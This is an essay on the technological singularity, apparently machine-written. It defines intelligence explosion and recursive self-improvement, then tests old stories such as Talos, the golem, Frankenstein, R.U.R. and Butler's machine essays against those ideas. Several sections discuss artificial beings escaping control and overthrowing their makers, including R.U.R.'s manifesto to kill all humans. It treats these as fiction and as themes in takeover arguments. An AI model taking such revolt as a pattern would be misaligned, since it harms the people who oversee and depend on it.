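# The technological singularity in fiction and as a technical idea

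## What the technological singularity is and how to recognise it in a story

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which superhuman intelligence takes over technical progress and human models of the future fail. Some authors use the term more narrowly, for a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the word in its technological sense in 1983. A 1993 essay by Vinge and a popular 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil then spread it.

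Stories about dangerous thinking machines are much older than that. Anders Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, finds the worry that machine reasoning might outpace human reasoning in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Tales of artificial beings, person-like creatures made by craft, magic or science rather than born, go back much further. Yet Sandberg's other early examples come from mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s. Either storytellers had the idea long before the theorists did, or the old stories contain something else that resembles it. Deciding between these requires definitions precise enough to rule some stories out.

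### Superintelligence and the loop that might produce it

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in nearly the same way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and he includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, doesn't qualify because it was superhuman only at chess. Chalmers distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse). Only AI++ is far enough above humans to be superintelligence, so a fictional robot that wins arguments with professors has probably reached AI+ at best.

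Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself or designs its successor, and the improved system then does the same. A chess program that gets better at chess through practice is not an example, because it does not get any better at making chess programs. The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too.

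An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that carries machine intelligence far beyond the human level in a short time. There is no fixed threshold for "short". Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI to AI+ and decades more for the step to AI++, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable and notes that some people would say days. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the research group Forethought distinguishes explosions by what AI improves: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. Training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, so the three types would not all run at the same speed.

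### Three meanings of one word

"Singularity" itself is harder to pin down. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings. One of them, the inflexion point, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean. He found three main groupings among the nine, and they match the three schools that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had described in "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim:

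- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so change comes faster and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. In the strong version the speeding-up follows smooth curves, and forecasters can use the curves to date inventions that nobody has made yet.
- **The event horizon**, a limit on prediction. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ from the present in kind. In the strong version nobody can foresee anything about it, because to know what a smarter mind would do you would have to be that smart yourself.
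- **The intelligence explosion.** Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction and surges up to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other, while the strong ones tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That person would contradict the strong event horizon claim by guessing what superhuman minds will do. They would also contradict the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress would depart from the old trend and run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

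Each of the core claims could also be true without the others. For example, human researchers with better instruments every year might invent things faster and faster, while no machine ever matches them. Change would then accelerate without a superhuman mind, and a forecaster with good data might still predict it quite well. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought the mathematician John von Neumann had only this sort of normal progress in mind when he spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in history.

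Suppose machine intelligence rises slowly and steadily for a century, far below the human level, then passes through the rather narrow human range and beyond it. Sandberg discusses this case, which he credits to Yudkowsky. Onlookers would see a sudden leap although progress had not accelerated. If the resulting machine never builds another, there is no intelligence explosion, but people would still be unable to work out its next move, for the same reason they could not work out Deep Blue's.

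An intelligence explosion could also happen by itself, in a world where technology had advanced slowly for generations until one program began to redesign itself. The details of the result would surely be unpredictable, but people who knew the machines' goals might still foresee the outcome, just as a spectator who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can predict that it will win. The strong event horizon claim seems to treat not knowing the steps as the same as not knowing the outcome, and it is overstated for that reason.

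None of the three meanings requires anything to become infinite. In mathematics, a finite-time singularity is growth so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Chalmers reserves a "very strict sense" of the word for speed and intelligence going to infinity, but he uses "singularity" to mean Good's loop, whether or not anything diverges. Sandberg doubts that more than a few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He complains that the word's association with mathematical singularities has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Recent philosophy often treats one of the three meanings as the cause of another. David Thorstad, for example, describes the hypothesis as an intelligence explosion that results in a singularity, by which he means a fundamental discontinuity in human history.

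### Kurzweil and accelerating change

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. Superhuman machines play a large part in his account, but his definition does not require them. He bases it on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each stage of evolution, biological or technical, supplies the tools for the next stage, which therefore arrives sooner. Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant at each step, while linear growth adds a constant. Kurzweil's illustration is a lake with lily pads on less than 1 per cent of its surface. While the owner is on holiday, the pads double seven times, which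 multiplies them by 128, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

As evidence, Kurzweil plots milestones against the time that passed before the next one, from two billion years between the origin of life and cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line. Because he might be suspected of picking events to fit, he also combined fifteen lists from reference books and other thinkers, and the points still fell near a straight line. This deals with his personal bias but not with one that all the compilers share, since they all live at the recent end of the list and remember recent events in finer detail. Kurzweil also says that the price-performance of computing doubles about every year. His figures for this depend much less on anyone's choice of milestones, but they concern information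 technology, not technology as a whole.

He also holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives roughly this total: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Using each decade's starting rate instead halves it. Either way, about seven-eighths of the total comes from the last three decades of the century, for which nobody has data, so the figure is a projection that assumes steady doubling rather than a measurement.

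Kurzweil does expect machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, but he treats this as a continuation of the old curve once unaided people think too slowly to sustain it. For Good, it would be a new process with its own cause. Kurzweil also says that growth rates will stay finite and that he finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the event horizon, and he expects people to merge with their machines. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review in Nautilus, reports that in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he openly distinguishes this merger from the more common picture of AI that directs its own growth.

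His dates have barely changed. In an interview for BBC Science Focus, *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he still gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The strong form of accelerating change allows him to name a year. But in the same interview he describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI" and likens it to something people cannot even imagine, which is the language of the event horizon. Since the leading advocate of one meaning switches to another within a few sentences, a casual reader of old science fiction will probably mix them up too.

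### A five-part test for stories

Whether an old story contains "the singularity" therefore depends on which meaning the reader has in mind. The test below fixes a demanding one. It is a home-made device and not a term from the literature. A story passes in full if it has all of these:

1. a made mind, which someone has built or otherwise brought about;
2. which surpasses its makers in general intelligence, and not just in strength or a single skill;
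3. which designs its successors, or redesigns itself;
4. with compounding gains, so that each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker;
5. and which leads to a future that people cannot forecast.

Accelerating change alone does not count towards this test, because a story about ever-faster inventions need not contain a superhuman mind, and Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". The test also requires that the superhuman mind be made, so a story about people who enhance themselves would do badly, even though Vinge counted brain-computer interfaces and biological improvement of the human intellect as routes to the singularity. The forecasting requirement applies only to the characters, because the author must know more than they do to write the story.

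Most stories will meet some of the criteria. In one invented example, a shipping company builds a robot navigator that out-thinks every captain alive, and within a year it has tricked the owners into handing over the fleet. Eighty years later it still commands the fleet, but it is no cleverer than on its first day at sea. The story has an artificial mind that surpasses its makers, and perhaps the owners can't predict what it will do next. But the robot designs nothing, so there is no recursive self-improvement and there are no gains to compound. The story is about losing control to a superior mind rather than about a singularity.

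In the next plot, people make all the improvements. Each winter the monks of a mountain observatory take their thinking engine apart and rebuild it with finer gears, until it knows more than the whole order. After the last monk dies, the engine goes on answering travellers' questions, but its answers never get any better. Human skill sets the pace throughout, and the engine never applies its intelligence to its own design. A reader could still easily mistake this for self-improvement, because the engine is so much better in the last chapter than in the first.

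The hardest case to spot is a series of machines whose gains shrink. A thinking machine designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still, but each gain in intelligence is half the size of the one before. The recursion is real, and the machines may well be smarter than the people around them, but their intelligence never passes a fixed limit. If the first gain is worth 10 points on some scale, all the gains together never add up to 20. The twelfth machine is already within a hundredth of a point of that limit, and nobody can tell it apart from the machine that designed it.

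This plot has a serious argument behind it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers pointed out that his argument defines each generation as exceeding the one before by at least some fixed minimum, which rules out a dwindling series. That settles the formal point, but Chalmers accepts that one can still ask whether real machines would keep up the minimum step. They might not, for instance, if the world holds only a finite stock of useful facts and each new one is harder to find. Sandberg shows that knowledge would then rise steeply at first and flatten out below a ceiling. Superintelligence would still be possible if that ceiling were high enough.

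Even the fixed minimum does not guarantee compounding, because equal steps at equal intervals produce steady growth that can continue for ever without exploding. Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements.

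The definition matters because a loose one covers too many stories. If a story needs only an artificial mind that causes trouble, then a tale about a clay servant that runs amok "predicts" the singularity, and so does nearly every robot story. Very few stories pass a strict test. The writer Damien Broderick discussed a range of science fiction in his commentary on Chalmers's article, and Chalmers remarked that most of those works show greater-than-human intelligence but very few centre on a recursive intelligence explosion. He thought John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" came closest, and he found less recursion than one might expect even in Vinge's fiction. Chalmers was commenting on Broderick's selection, not surveying the genre, but his remarks suggest that the count depends heavily on the third and fourth parts of the test.

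Readers can also easily misapply a strict test by filling in missing parts from what they already know, so a part should count only if the story itself supplies it. Someone who knows Good's argument will feel sure that the shipping company's clever navigator would go on to build a better one, but the plot doesn't include that step, which comes from Good's 1965 paper.

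## Artificial beings that rebel against or replace their makers

The oldest stories that might contain the idea of the singularity are about artificial beings that escape their makers' control or take their makers' place. Four examples, spanning more than two thousand years, are the bronze giant Talos of Greek myth, the clay golem of Jewish legend, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* The questions to ask about each are who makes the being, what it can do, how control over it fails, and whether it can make or improve others of its kind.

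### Talos and the golem

The *Argonautica*, a Greek epic written by Apollonius of Rhodes in the third century BC, includes the story of Talos, a bronze man who circles Crete three times a day and throws rocks at ships that try to land. His only weak point is a vein at the ankle. When the Argonauts approach on their way home with the Golden Fleece, the sorceress Medea bewitches him from the ship. He grazes his ankle on a rock, and the fluid that keeps him alive runs out like molten lead.

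It is not certain that anyone made Talos. In Apollonius, he is the last of a race of bronze men, and Zeus gave him to Europa to guard Crete. The *Library*, a later handbook of myth ascribed to Apollodorus, also includes a version in which the smith god Hephaestus gave him to King Minos. In either case, Talos never rebels or builds anything, and he guards the island until an enemy disables him.

The golem is clearly artificial, but it is harmless in the early version. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. The runaway golem appears much later, in a legend that Jacob Grimm, the collector of fairy tales, published in 1808 and attributed to Polish Jews. People shape a man from clay and bring it to life with the name of God. The golem cannot speak, but it understands orders and does the housework.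 Its forehead bears the Hebrew word *emeth*, "truth". It grows every day until it is bigger and stronger than anyone in the house. Its makers then rub out the first letter, leaving *meth*, "dead", and it collapses into clay. One careless owner lets his golem grow until he can't reach its forehead. He orders it to pull off his boots, rubs out the letter when it bends down, and dies under the falling clay.

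This golem can be switched off only while it is small, which is a real and surprisingly modern problem of control. Its body grows, which could be mistaken for self-improvement, but it doesn't cause that growth, become any cleverer, or make another golem.

### Frankenstein's unfinished companion

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), the maker is a student of science. Victor Frankenstein collects materials from dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, builds a man and brings him to life. He makes the creature about eight feet tall because working with small parts would slow him down. When it comes to life, he is so appalled that he runs out of the room, losing whatever control he had over it.

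The creature is stronger and faster than a human being and bears cold better. It learns to speak and read by spying on a family in a cottage, and soon reads *Paradise Lost*. It also outwits Victor more than once. None of this puts it beyond human intelligence, though, and its failure to use Victor's journal counts strongly against self-improvement. The creature finds the journal in the clothes it took from the laboratory. The journal covers the four months before its creation and describes every step of the work. The creature can read it, but when it wants a companion, it pleads with Victor and threatens him until he agrees to make one, and never considers using the instructions itself.

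Victor starts making the companion on a remote Scottish island, then has second thoughts. He fears that she might refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed, that she might be far more malignant than her mate, or that the two might hate each other. Even if the pair emigrated to the New World as promised, they would want children, and "a race of devils" might then threaten the survival of the human species. He tears the half-finished body to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

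This is an argument about human extinction, and Victor gives up his own safety because of it. He expects the creatures' population to grow. If each couple raised four children who did the same, the numbers would double every generation, and two creatures would have more than two million descendants in the twentieth generation, after some five or six centuries. This exponential growth requires no gain in intelligence, and nothing in Victor's reasoning implies that the children would be cleverer than their parents or interested in how to build better creatures. He also does not consider making a companion who cannot bear children, a precaution that Čapek's engineers take without saving anyone.

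### The Robots of R.U.R.

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the first English version of a play Čapek wrote in 1920, is set on an island run by a company that manufactures artificial people. These Robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and tries to make a real human being, to prove that God is unnecessary. The one man he makes takes ten years to complete and lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, wants workers, so he leaves out whatever a worker can do without. In the Czech text, the general manager, Domin, remarks that old Rossum insisted on copying everything, down to the appendix, the tonsils and even the sex glands, which people made in a factory hardly need.

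The finished Robots remember everything, want nothing and wear out after about twenty years. Each replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. Human managers are responsible for the play's rapid technical progress, which has cut the price of a Robot from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years. Young Rossum once tried to build "Super-Robots" twelve feet tall, but their limbs kept snapping off.

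Humans lose control of the Robots in stages over the next ten years. American workers smash the Robots that have taken their jobs, and people give the Robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers. Finally, the Robots organise at Havre and issue a manifesto ordering Robots everywhere to kill all humans and then go back to work.

The besieged managers argue about who is to blame for the revolt. Dr. Gall, the head of research, confesses that three years earlier he began secretly altering the Robots' "irritability". Helena, Domin's wife, had begged him to give them souls, hoping that they would not hate people if they were more human. Gall says he altered a few hundred, which Busman, the business manager, calculates is one in a million and "of no consequence whatsoever". Busman instead blames the sheer number of Robots, which he attributes to demand.

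Čapek doesn't settle whether Gall or Busman is right about the cause of the revolt. Gall's explanation accounts better for how it starts, because the Robots' leader, Radius, is one of the models he altered, and a few hundred ringleaders may be enough to start a revolt. Busman's accounts better for why it succeeds. Both explanations make humans the cause, since Gall redesigned some Robots, customers ordered millions more, and no Robot ever changed another.

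In the epilogue, the Robots cannot make more Robots, let alone improve themselves. On the morning of the attack, Helena burned both copies of Rossum's formula because human beings had stopped having children and she wanted the factory to close. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal, but their machines produce only shapeless clods instead of new Robots. Eight million Robots have died in that year, and within twenty years none will be left. They beg Alquist for the secret, and one of them tells him, "The Robots can do anything that human beings show them."

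That sentence weakens their manifesto's claim that Robots are more intelligent than people. The formula is very difficult, and Gall himself thought he might need years of experiments to recover it. But the Robots leave the research to Alquist, who protests that he is only a builder and has never been a learned man. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. By the same reasoning, the Robots are not better than people at everything, because they cannot do what old Rossum did.

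The Robots want more of the same model rather than a better one. In the Czech text, Damon, a Robot who speaks for the Robots' world government, promises to build "a thousand steam mothers" that will pour out a river of life, "nothing but Robots". The 1923 English version omits this speech and gives Damon's part in the scene to Radius. Both versions end with two of Gall's Robots, Primus and a second Helena, who have fallen in love. Alquist calls them Adam and Eve. Any descendants they have would be born rather than designed.

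*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas posted on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the play *R.U.R.* under the heading "Robots as an existential risk" and describes robots that "grow in power and intelligence". The heading is fair, since nearly everyone dies, but the description is misleading. The Robots mainly gain numbers and weapons, both of which people supplied, and Gall gave better brains to a few hundred at most. The timeline credits the intelligence explosion to Good, under 1959, not to Čapek.

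### How the four stories score

| Story | Made mind | Surpasses its makers | Designs successors or itself | Compounding gains | Future people cannot forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | Only in some versions | No | No | No | No |
| The golem (Grimm's version) | Barely: it obeys but cannot speak | Only in size and strength | No | No | No |
| *Frankenstein* | Yes | In body; not shown in mind | No | No | No |
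| *R.U.R.* | Yes | Claimed, but the epilogue undercuts it | No | No | No |

The last column reflects the fact that the dangers in these works could be foreseen. In *R.U.R.*, Busman says that they might have known the Robots would one day be stronger than human beings, and Alquist predicts the end of mankind before the attack begins. Victor can describe the future he fears in some detail. These characters fail to act on a forecast, or make it too late, which is different from facing minds whose plans they could not follow.

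There is still a good case for continuity between these stories and the singularity. People who worry about superintelligent machines mostly fear losing control of them or being replaced by them, and both fears already appear in these stories. In *R.U.R.*, Gall even explains why nobody stops in time. The universities are petitioning for fewer Robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". He says that anyone who called for a complete halt would be stoned to death. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, a study of artificial intelligence in science fiction, quotes part of this speech as the "complex challenge" that the Robots embody. Replacement also begins well before the rebellion. Births have stopped by the time the Robots attack, and Gall suspects that people are dying out because they have become superfluous.

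The case against is that no machine in any of the four stories designs a better machine. The stories differ most clearly from Good's argument in what happens after the makers die. In *Frankenstein*, the creature announces after Victor's death that it will burn itself on a funeral pyre, and in *R.U.R.* the Robots have twenty years left once the engineers are dead. In Good's argument, progress would continue unchanged if the engineers died, because the machines would already be doing the engineers' work.

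The case against counting these stories as early versions of the singularity is stronger, because the loop of self-improvement distinguishes the singularity from the general fear of a dangerous servant. The stories do share the problem of control with it, but that problem does not depend on superintelligence and arises even with a mute golem that has grown too tall.

### Parents, workers and holy men

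These stories also had their own subjects. The Talmud's account of the mute man follows Rava's remark that the righteous could create a world if they wished. The account is about how close a holy man can come to God's power of creation, and the created man's silence shows the limit. Someone looking for early robots would take that silence for a missing feature.

*Frankenstein* is largely about what a maker owes to the thing he makes. On the title page, Shelley quotes Adam's complaint to God in *Paradise Lost* that he never asked for life: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay". The creature makes the same complaint to Victor and tells him, "Do your duty towards me." The subtitle refers to Prometheus. According to the notes to *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, an online edition at the University of Virginia, he hid fire in a fennel stalk to bring it to humans and suffered terribly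 for it. Prometheus stood by the people he had helped, but Victor deserts his creature on its first night and on his deathbed still does not find his conduct blameworthy.

Little of this survived in the popular use of the name. By 1931 Hugo Gernsback, who had founded the first science fiction magazine, was scolding writers for suggesting that "the machines and science are becoming a Frankenstein monster", as Hipple reports. In that phrase the monster is technology itself, and it naturally becomes dangerous. In the novel, the creature says it was benevolent until misery made it a fiend. It may just be making excuses for its murders, but a reader who takes the book as a forecast about technology never has to decide whether to believe it.

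*R.U.R.* is about work. The Czech word *robota*, the source of "robot", means serfdom or arduous drudgery, according to Penguin Random House's page for *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*. Domin believes that the Robots will end poverty and free everybody from degrading labour. Alquist answers that there was some virtue in toil, and later says that the shareholders' dividends have ruined mankind. The Robots' manifesto, addressed to "Robots throughout the world", sounds like a call to the workers of the world, and Hipple reads the play as a reflection on "proletarian liberation". A review in Issues in Science and Technology focuses on the humans, who are in danger of becoming drudges and build Robots to get their humanity back. When Helena first meets the managers, she mistakes them for Robots and offers to liberate them, a comic scene that probably also suggests the managers have become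 like Robots themselves.

Čapek objected to the attention the Robots received. After G. B. Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed the play publicly in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", a remark quoted in a Seton Hill University guide to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The text supports him. When Domin believes that the revolt has failed, he plans to open a factory in every country rather than close the existing one. The new factories will make Robots of different colours and languages who will hate each other for ages, so that humanity will be safe. A reader waiting for the machines to become too clever could easily overlook this speech, which is surely aimed at the nationalism of Europe just after the First World War.

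## Machines that evolve: Samuel Butler and George Eliot

Grimm's golem and Frankenstein's creature have no ancestors or descendants. In the middle of the nineteenth century, writers began to think of machines as lines of descent in which each generation improves on the one before. Machines making other machines, a familiar sight in British factories by the 1840s, encouraged this idea. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, recounts that the narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby* sees this in Manchester and finds it the "mystery of mysteries". Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) also encouraged the idea by explaining how complex animals could descend from simple ones.

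Within a year, Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray had compared the two kinds of development. He described how people alter their boats, keep the alterations that work and stop using the worst types, so that one original boat leads to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Gray added that the variations would pass from boat to boat "if boats could engender". Three years later, Samuel Butler wrote about machines as if they could reproduce.

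### Butler's argument of 1863

Butler (1835–1902) was a Cambridge graduate who had gone to New Zealand to farm sheep, and he got hold of Darwin's book soon after he arrived. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines have developed much faster than animals and plants. They began with the lever and have already reached the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship.
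2. They have developed by descent. Usefulness to people plays the part that natural selection plays among animals. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.
3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will do for machines what intellect has done for people.
4. More and more people spend their lives tending machines, so humanity is already becoming their servant.
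5. In the course of ages, therefore, machines will become the dominant race, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler expects this servitude to be comfortable. Machines will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so they will treat people kindly, as people treat their livestock. He says that the building will "remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he concedes that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". If machines are kind only because they need people to reproduce, then people who try to make machines that reproduce by themselves are working to remove their own protection.

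Butler ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He says that anyone who calls this impossible has proved that our servitude to machines has already begun. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people are servants of wheat, since they could not give it up without mass starvation.

### Who does the selecting

The first premise is hard to dispute. The thirteenth-century clock developed into the Victorian watch in about six hundred years, while the human body barely changed. But the watch improved on the clock by being smaller and more convenient, and rapid improvement of this kind does not show that machines are developing minds.

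The second premise matters most for the comparison with the singularity. A sheep breeder chooses which lambs to breed from, but the ewes produce the lambs and chance produces the differences between them. People have a much larger role in the descent of machines, because an inventor thinks of the change, customers decide whether it is worth having, and a factory makes the copies. Butler's machines therefore depend on people even more than sheep do.

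Alfred Marshall, who later became a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined a line of machines that would not need people. In "Ye Machine", a talk he gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, he described a device full of wheels. When two wheels happened to turn together, the machine would join them with a loose band. Each repetition would tighten the band, until turning one wheel reliably turned the other. This is a mechanical model of learning by association. Marshall added that such a machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and that those best at finding fuel would stay active longest. He also suggested that a very powerful machine might discover laws of nature unknown to people, and dig its own coal in places where nobody had heard of any.

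Marshall's machines can reproduce and might out-think people, but he does not seem to have connected the two abilities. The brilliant machine uses its discoveries to find coal, and its descendants improve by accident. In I. J. Good's 1965 argument, by contrast, the machine uses its intelligence to design the next machine.

| Line of descent | Where new variations come from | What decides between them | What makes the copies |
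|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Chance | Survival and reproduction | The animals |
| Farm animals | Chance | The breeder's choice | The animals |
| Butler's machines (1863) | Human inventors | Usefulness to people | People, with the help of machines |
| Marshall's machines (about 1867) | Accident | Success in getting fuel and staying active | The machines |
| Good's ultraintelligent machines (1965) | Design by the previous machine | The previous machine's judgement | Not essential to the argument |

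In Butler's account people do the inventing, so they also set the pace, as the monks did with their thinking engine. The machines evolve through human breeders rather than recursive self-improvement, and Butler allows "ages" for this.

Butler points out that machinery already helps to produce machinery, which forms a partial loop. A more accurate lathe can cut the parts for one that is more accurate still. Such gains can compound, a form of accelerating change, as long as engineers take part in every round.

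The third premise is the weakest. The governor on a steam engine shows what self-regulation meant at the time. Two metal balls spin with the engine, and when it runs too fast they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, so the engine corrects its own speed without supervision. Improving the governor makes the speed steadier but doesn't add any understanding of engines, and Butler gives no reason to think that combining many such devices would produce an intellect. His conclusion hardly mentions intelligence either. He says that people will be inferior to machines in power and self-control, and he dwells on the machines' freedom from envy, avarice and guilt.

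The fourth premise conflicts with Butler's own comparison. He treats the people who feed and repair machines as slaves, but people also feed horses and call the vet for sick ones, and he assumes that people are the horses' masters. Tending something therefore does not settle who is in charge. If the master is the one who controls the breeding, then people are the machines' masters too.

A better argument for Butler's side, though, is that people can select machines without controlling how machines evolve. Each factory owner has good reason to choose the better engine, since an owner who refused would lose business to one who did not, but nobody chooses the overall result. Dr. Gall describes the same trap in *R.U.R.* People could conceivably breed machines into a position of power without wanting to, but that would not make the machines any better at designing machines.

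### Machines as limbs

Two years later, Butler argued for nearly the opposite view in the same newspaper. *Lucubratio Ebria*, published on 29 July 1865, has a title that means something like "drunken night thoughts", and it opens with a glass of hot whisky and water. Butler now says that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, was wrong to treat machines as creatures with identities of their own. He argues that machines are extra limbs that people add to their bodies, and he calls a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

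Butler begins with an ape that picks up a stick. Over millions of years, carrying sticks accustoms the ape's descendants to walking upright, and they discover that a stick is also a weapon and a lever. As the body becomes more versatile, the mind has more to handle and examine, so it grows too and invents more tools, which Butler counts as limbs. He describes a nineteenth-century Englishman as keeping his memory in a pocket-book and growing an umbrella when it rains, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He extends the joke to wealth, concluding that the Rothschilds, who can set the most horsepower in motion, are the most astonishing organisms the world has ever seen.

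Both essays rely on the same evidence, the extraordinary speed of mechanical progress. In 1863 Butler takes it as a sign that machines are overtaking people, and in 1865 as a sign that people are overtaking everything else. Both views predict better machines every year. They differ over whose purposes the machines serve, which can't be judged from the speed of progress.

The 1865 essay also comes closer to describing compounding gains than the earlier letter did. Better tools lead to better minds, which lead to better tools, and Butler says that the resulting change in man's physical powers is "greater and greater" every century. The minds in this loop are human, so the essay fails the first part of the five-part test, which requires a made mind, but it does rather well on the fourth. Butler's enhanced people only have more equipment and are still perfectly comprehensible, although a modern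 reader might see in the essay the route to the singularity through human enhancement that Vinge described in 1993.

### The Book of the Machines

Butler returned to machines in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Erewhon is an imaginary country whose people destroyed their machines after reading a treatise on the danger they posed, and the chapters set out the treatise's argument.

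The treatise's main addition concerns reproduction. In 1863, Butler had made fun of the idea of courtship between steam engines. The treatise argues that machines can have a reproductive system without each machine producing a copy of itself. Many plants cannot reproduce without a bee, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. The treatise compares a complicated machine to "a city or society". Nearly all machines are already made by other machines, so on this view they already have a reproductive system, which includes people.

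This is a clever answer to the objection that machines can't breed, but the comparison with bees overlooks the knowledge that engineers need. A bee can carry pollen without knowing anything about flowers, but an engineer has to understand an engine to build one, and understand it better still to improve it. If everyone forgot how engines worked, this supposed reproduction would stop, just as production stops in *R.U.R.* after the formula burns.

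The treatise is also gloomier than the 1863 letter. The letter presented machines as kindly masters, but the treatise describes them as closer to parasites that prey on people's preference for material comfort over spiritual interests. People put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better", and the writer sees no limit to what the accumulated improvements might achieve. Machines may also equalise people's powers so much that a strong body no longer helps anyone survive, and the human body may wither into a useless remnant.

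Accumulated improvements need not compound, however, and the treatise does not give the machines any part in choosing or designing them.

### Whether Butler meant it

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the machine chapters were an attempt to make Darwin look ridiculous. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, calling the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and saying he first developed it "for mere fun". When he put it into the novel, he also wanted to show how plausible an absurd claim can become with a little ingenuity and some distortion of scientific method. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity, which argues from the natural world to religious truth. He hid this because *Erewhon* already contained as much heresy as he dared to publish, and because he thought an explanation would spoil the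 joke.

Butler made a similar statement publicly in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*. He denies any wish to laugh at Darwin and calls the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but still doesn't name the book he was aiming at. In his letter to Darwin of 30 May 1872, he mentions this preface with some relief, saying that he has now cleared himself of intending any "villainy by the machines".

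These statements are not completely reliable. Butler admired Darwin, had good reason to reassure him, and visited his house eight days after the first letter. He had also worked on the idea for nine years, which suggests it was more than fun to him. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the novel's arguments as Butler's own thinking because they develop his earlier essays.

That inference is doubtful, because the earlier essays contradict each other. "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of the 1863 letter, came out in London on 1 July 1865, and *Lucubratio Ebria*, which rebuts it, came out in Christchurch on 29 July. Someone who feared the machines would hardly have contradicted himself four weeks later. Butler told Darwin in a letter of 1 October 1865 that he was studying art and did anything else "only by play". He was not talking about machines in particular, but the remark is consistent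 with his having written the essays in play.

In his 1901 preface, Butler says that the second article, which treats machines "from a different point of view", eventually led him to the theory of *Life and Habit* (1877), which he believes to be quite sound. He makes no such claim for the idea that machines will take over. Most likely, he took the idea of machines as limbs seriously and enjoyed arguing for the takeover as an exercise.

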